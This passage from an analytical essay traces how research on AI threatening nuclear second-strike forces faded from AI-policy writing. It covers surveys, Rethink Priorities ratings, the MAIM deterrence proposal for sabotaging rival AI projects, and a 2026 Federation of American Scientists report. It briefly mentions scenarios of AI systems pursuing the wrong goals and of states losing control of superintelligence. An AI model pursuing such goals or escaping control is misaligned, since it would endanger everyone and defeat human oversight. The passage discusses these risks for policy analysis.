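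Researchers also moved between fields. By 2020 Zwetsloot was at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, co-writing research on the immigration plans of AI specialists. Lohn, the engineer who co-wrote the RAND paper, later wrote for CSET too, including a May 2026 paper on expressing uncertainty about AI risk without probabilities. Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind. Horowitz went to the Pentagon and later returned to strategic stability in his 2026 article.

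People who knew the argument well, including Lohn, moved into AI policy and mostly worked on other subjects, so separate careers can't be the whole explanation. Four careers are too few to establish why, but one likely reason is that AI companies and think tanks on emerging technology have more use for work on chips, skilled workers and model safety than for more research on mobile missiles.

### Importance and influence

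The remaining explanation is that people worried about extinction ranked AI takeover above nuclear war. A survey from August 2020 gives this only partial support. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke and colleagues (2021) wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, including some at CSET, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. One scenario was a war, fought with nuclear or other weapons, that AI had helped to cause.

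Although respondents disagreed a great deal, overall they gave the scenarios, including war, roughly equal chances. But three of the other scenarios involved AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. If all six options had exactly equal shares, those three would total a half and war a sixth. The survey question was also about what would have gone wrong, not what researchers should work on. And many researchers think a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone, so someone who cares mainly about extinction may give it a low priority even if it is much more likely than an AI takeover.

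Aird and Aldred's long 2023 blog post, *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, came closer to addressing the question of priorities. They wrote it for Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They rated 17 developments by importance, likelihood and "steerability", meaning how much people like them could influence the outcome.

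| Development | Importance | Likelihood | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection of nuclear forces | Medium/high | Medium/high | Medium/low |
| Advances in AI capabilities | Medium/high | Medium/high | Medium |
| Cyberattack or defence | Medium/high | Medium/high | Medium |
| More AI in nuclear command systems | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Missile defence | Medium | Medium | Medium/low |

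They quoted Geist and Lohn at length, along with Lieber and Press. They rated better detection as important as advances in AI itself and more important than AI in nuclear command systems, although governments have since made promises only about those systems. Five of the 17 developments scored medium/high or better for importance, and of those five, only detection scored below medium for steerability.

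According to a footnote, influencing most of these technologies would require the movement to persuade the American government or, to a lesser extent, the British one, since Russia, China and North Korea would be much harder to reach. For some developments, especially in AI, the movement might also be able to influence scientists and company laboratories. A researcher who wants to make a difference could therefore accept the whole nuclear argument and still decide to work on AI companies.

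Aird and Aldred call their ratings very quick, rough guesses, and they removed some material because drawing attention to a dangerous technology might do harm. Aird also stopped researching nuclear risk before finishing the post. One unfinished post is weak evidence about a whole field, but it suggests that a lack of influence is a better explanation than a low opinion of the danger.

### The case for leaving it to arms control

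On this view the division of labour was sensible. Arms control specialists know how launchers move, the range at which sonar can detect a submarine, and what earlier treaties allowed. They also have access to governments, which alone can negotiate the measures that would protect second-strike forces. American officials came to RAND's third workshop, and SIPRI brought together experts from rival nuclear states.

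Learning the subject takes years, and clever outsiders can get it badly wrong, as most of RAND's own strategists did about Soviet air bases in the 1950s. An AI safety researcher who switched to mobile missiles would have added little at first and would have left the small field working on how to control advanced AI.

Maas and colleagues argue the opposite, that researchers who study global catastrophes have, with a few exceptions, paid little attention to how military AI could cause one. These researchers did study military technology, but mainly for lessons about governing AI. They looked at giant scientific projects, whether scientists can keep dangerous knowledge secret, and whether arms control works. Such studies don't examine in detail whether military AI could itself lead to disaster, even though armed forces are already adopting it, many without clear safety standards.

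Military AI was relatively neglected in this field, but it did get some attention, most of which went to autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons. At least one adviser to donors had also taken an interest. In an online version of the chapter, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke point readers to a report on military AI from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving.

Both sides have a point, because the research involves two different jobs. Negotiating limits on weapons belongs with arms control, but judging what AI will be able to do, and when, falls outside that field, and arms control specialists needed more help with it. For example, SIPRI's forecast of how slowly armed forces would adopt the latest AI held up poorly. Geist's later work on deception shows what such help can offer, since it took up an idea that a group including an AI specialist had raised at RAND's San Francisco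 workshop. AI researchers could also use public recordings to test how much farther away a hunter can hear a submarine with their methods.

Work in arms control didn't always stay on the subject either. Its best-known result with governments is the promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which doesn't make launchers harder to find.

### Deterrence applied to AI projects

Nuclear strategy returned to AI policy in 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied deterrence to the development of AI itself. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the AI company Scale AI.

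*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a state racing to build superintelligence. The state might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and may be able to dominate its rivals. Either outcome gives the rivals a reason to stop the project. Their spies can tamper with the model, their hackers can spoil its training or attack a data centre's cooling, and their missiles can destroy the building. A state that expects this has little reason to start the race. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In the Lawfare podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks says that the acronym is largely an allusion to mutual assured destruction.

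Much of the strategy consists of such analogies. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences becomes a model for agreeing not to fortify data centres. The strategy proposes building data centres in remote places, just as superpowers put missile silos far from cities. It treats AI chips like uranium, as a material to track and keep from terrorists.

But Hendrycks and colleagues do include the second-strike argument, suggesting in a passage on possible "superweapons" that AI might expose submarines, pinpoint mobile launchers or produce a missile defence that stops retaliation. In the podcast, Hendrycks gives the first two as examples of capabilities that might lead a superpower to sabotage a rival's project. He contrasts them with help in making biological weapons, which superpowers share an interest in keeping from terrorists. The contrast fits the rules for frontier AI well, because their tests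 for weapons uplift deal with a danger that rival governments share, while a system that tracks launchers is dangerous because it gives one government an advantage over another.

But the argument is only a premise. The passage doesn't explain how AI would find a submarine, at what range, or how many warheads an attacker would need for each launcher. It cites the nuclear research only once, referring to Geist's 2023 book for the "fog of war machine", which it lists as a possible superweapon that hides a state's intentions and capabilities. Geist also saw such deception as a way to keep nuclear forces safe.

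The analogy with nuclear deterrence breaks down at an important point. Mutual assured destruction depends on weapons that survive an attack, while MAIM depends on data centres that don't. A threat to retaliate has no deadline, but a rival has to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds. A simplified form of Ellsberg's calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a state loses M if its rival's project succeeds, and S through retaliation if it sabotages the project. It believes the project will succeed with probability p. Sabotage is the smaller loss when

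p × M > S, or p > S/M

If M is 100 and a covert cyberattack costs 10, the state will attack once it thinks the project has more than a 10 per cent chance. If its only option is a missile strike costing 60, it will wait until the chance passes 60 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they won't need missiles. Better cyberattacks make the threat more believable and each attack less destructive, but they also justify attacking on much weaker suspicion, and the target might turn out to be a data centre that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that report whether a site is following the rules without revealing its secrets.

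The research of 2017 to 2020 could help here, because much of a nuclear power's loss to a superintelligent rival would be its ability to retaliate. If its submarines would stay hidden even from that rival, M might be 40 instead of 100, and the threshold for a covert attack would rise from 10 to 25 per cent. Protecting second-strike forces would then also make attacks on data centres less likely.

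### What the Federation of American Scientists took up

The Federation of American Scientists was a natural meeting place for the two fields. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded it in 1945. The Future of Life Institute funded the federation's 2026 report, and more than 300 people attended the workshops that informed it.

The report's section on strategic stability describes four dangers. A government may mistake a faulty AI output for a hostile act. Faster analysis may leave leaders less time to decide. A conventional strike on a sensor or command post may look like an attack on nuclear forces. And leaders can't easily take back an order to strike or a public accusation.

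All four are about speed and misunderstanding, and none depends on AI being able to find a launcher. "Survivable retaliation" appears once, in a list of things that superintelligence might make harder to sustain. The nuclear worst cases in the next section are radiological "dirty bombs", attacks on nuclear facilities, and errors in warning or command systems.

The report's method may be part of the reason. It defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where a threat comes from someone who might do harm and a vulnerability is a weakness in a system or institution. An official in Washington would not see an American launcher tracker that works well as a threat or a vulnerability. But Kent's arithmetic implies that the tracker gives both sides a stronger reason to strike first. An analyst could count the rival's fear as a threat, but the formula would then favour better defences against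 the rival over restraint with the tracker.

A count shows how far the original research has dropped out of view. All five works in the table discuss AI and nuclear weapons for readers interested in AI policy or catastrophic risk.

| Work | Refers to the 2018 RAND paper | Refers to Lieber and Press's 2017 article |
|---|---|---|
| Dafoe's research agenda, 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| Zwetsloot's syllabus, 2018 | Yes | Yes |
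| Aird and Aldred, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | No | No |
| Federation of American Scientists, section on strategic stability, 2026 | No | No |

Five works are a small sample, and a proper count would cover hundreds of papers and track citations in both directions. Still, distance between institutions can't explain the last two rows. Hendrycks and colleagues cite four other RAND publications among their 52 references, on subjects such as drones and the theft of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists cites Horowitz's 2026 article on strategic stability, and cites *Superintelligence Strategy* when warning that states might attack a competitor's AI infrastructure.
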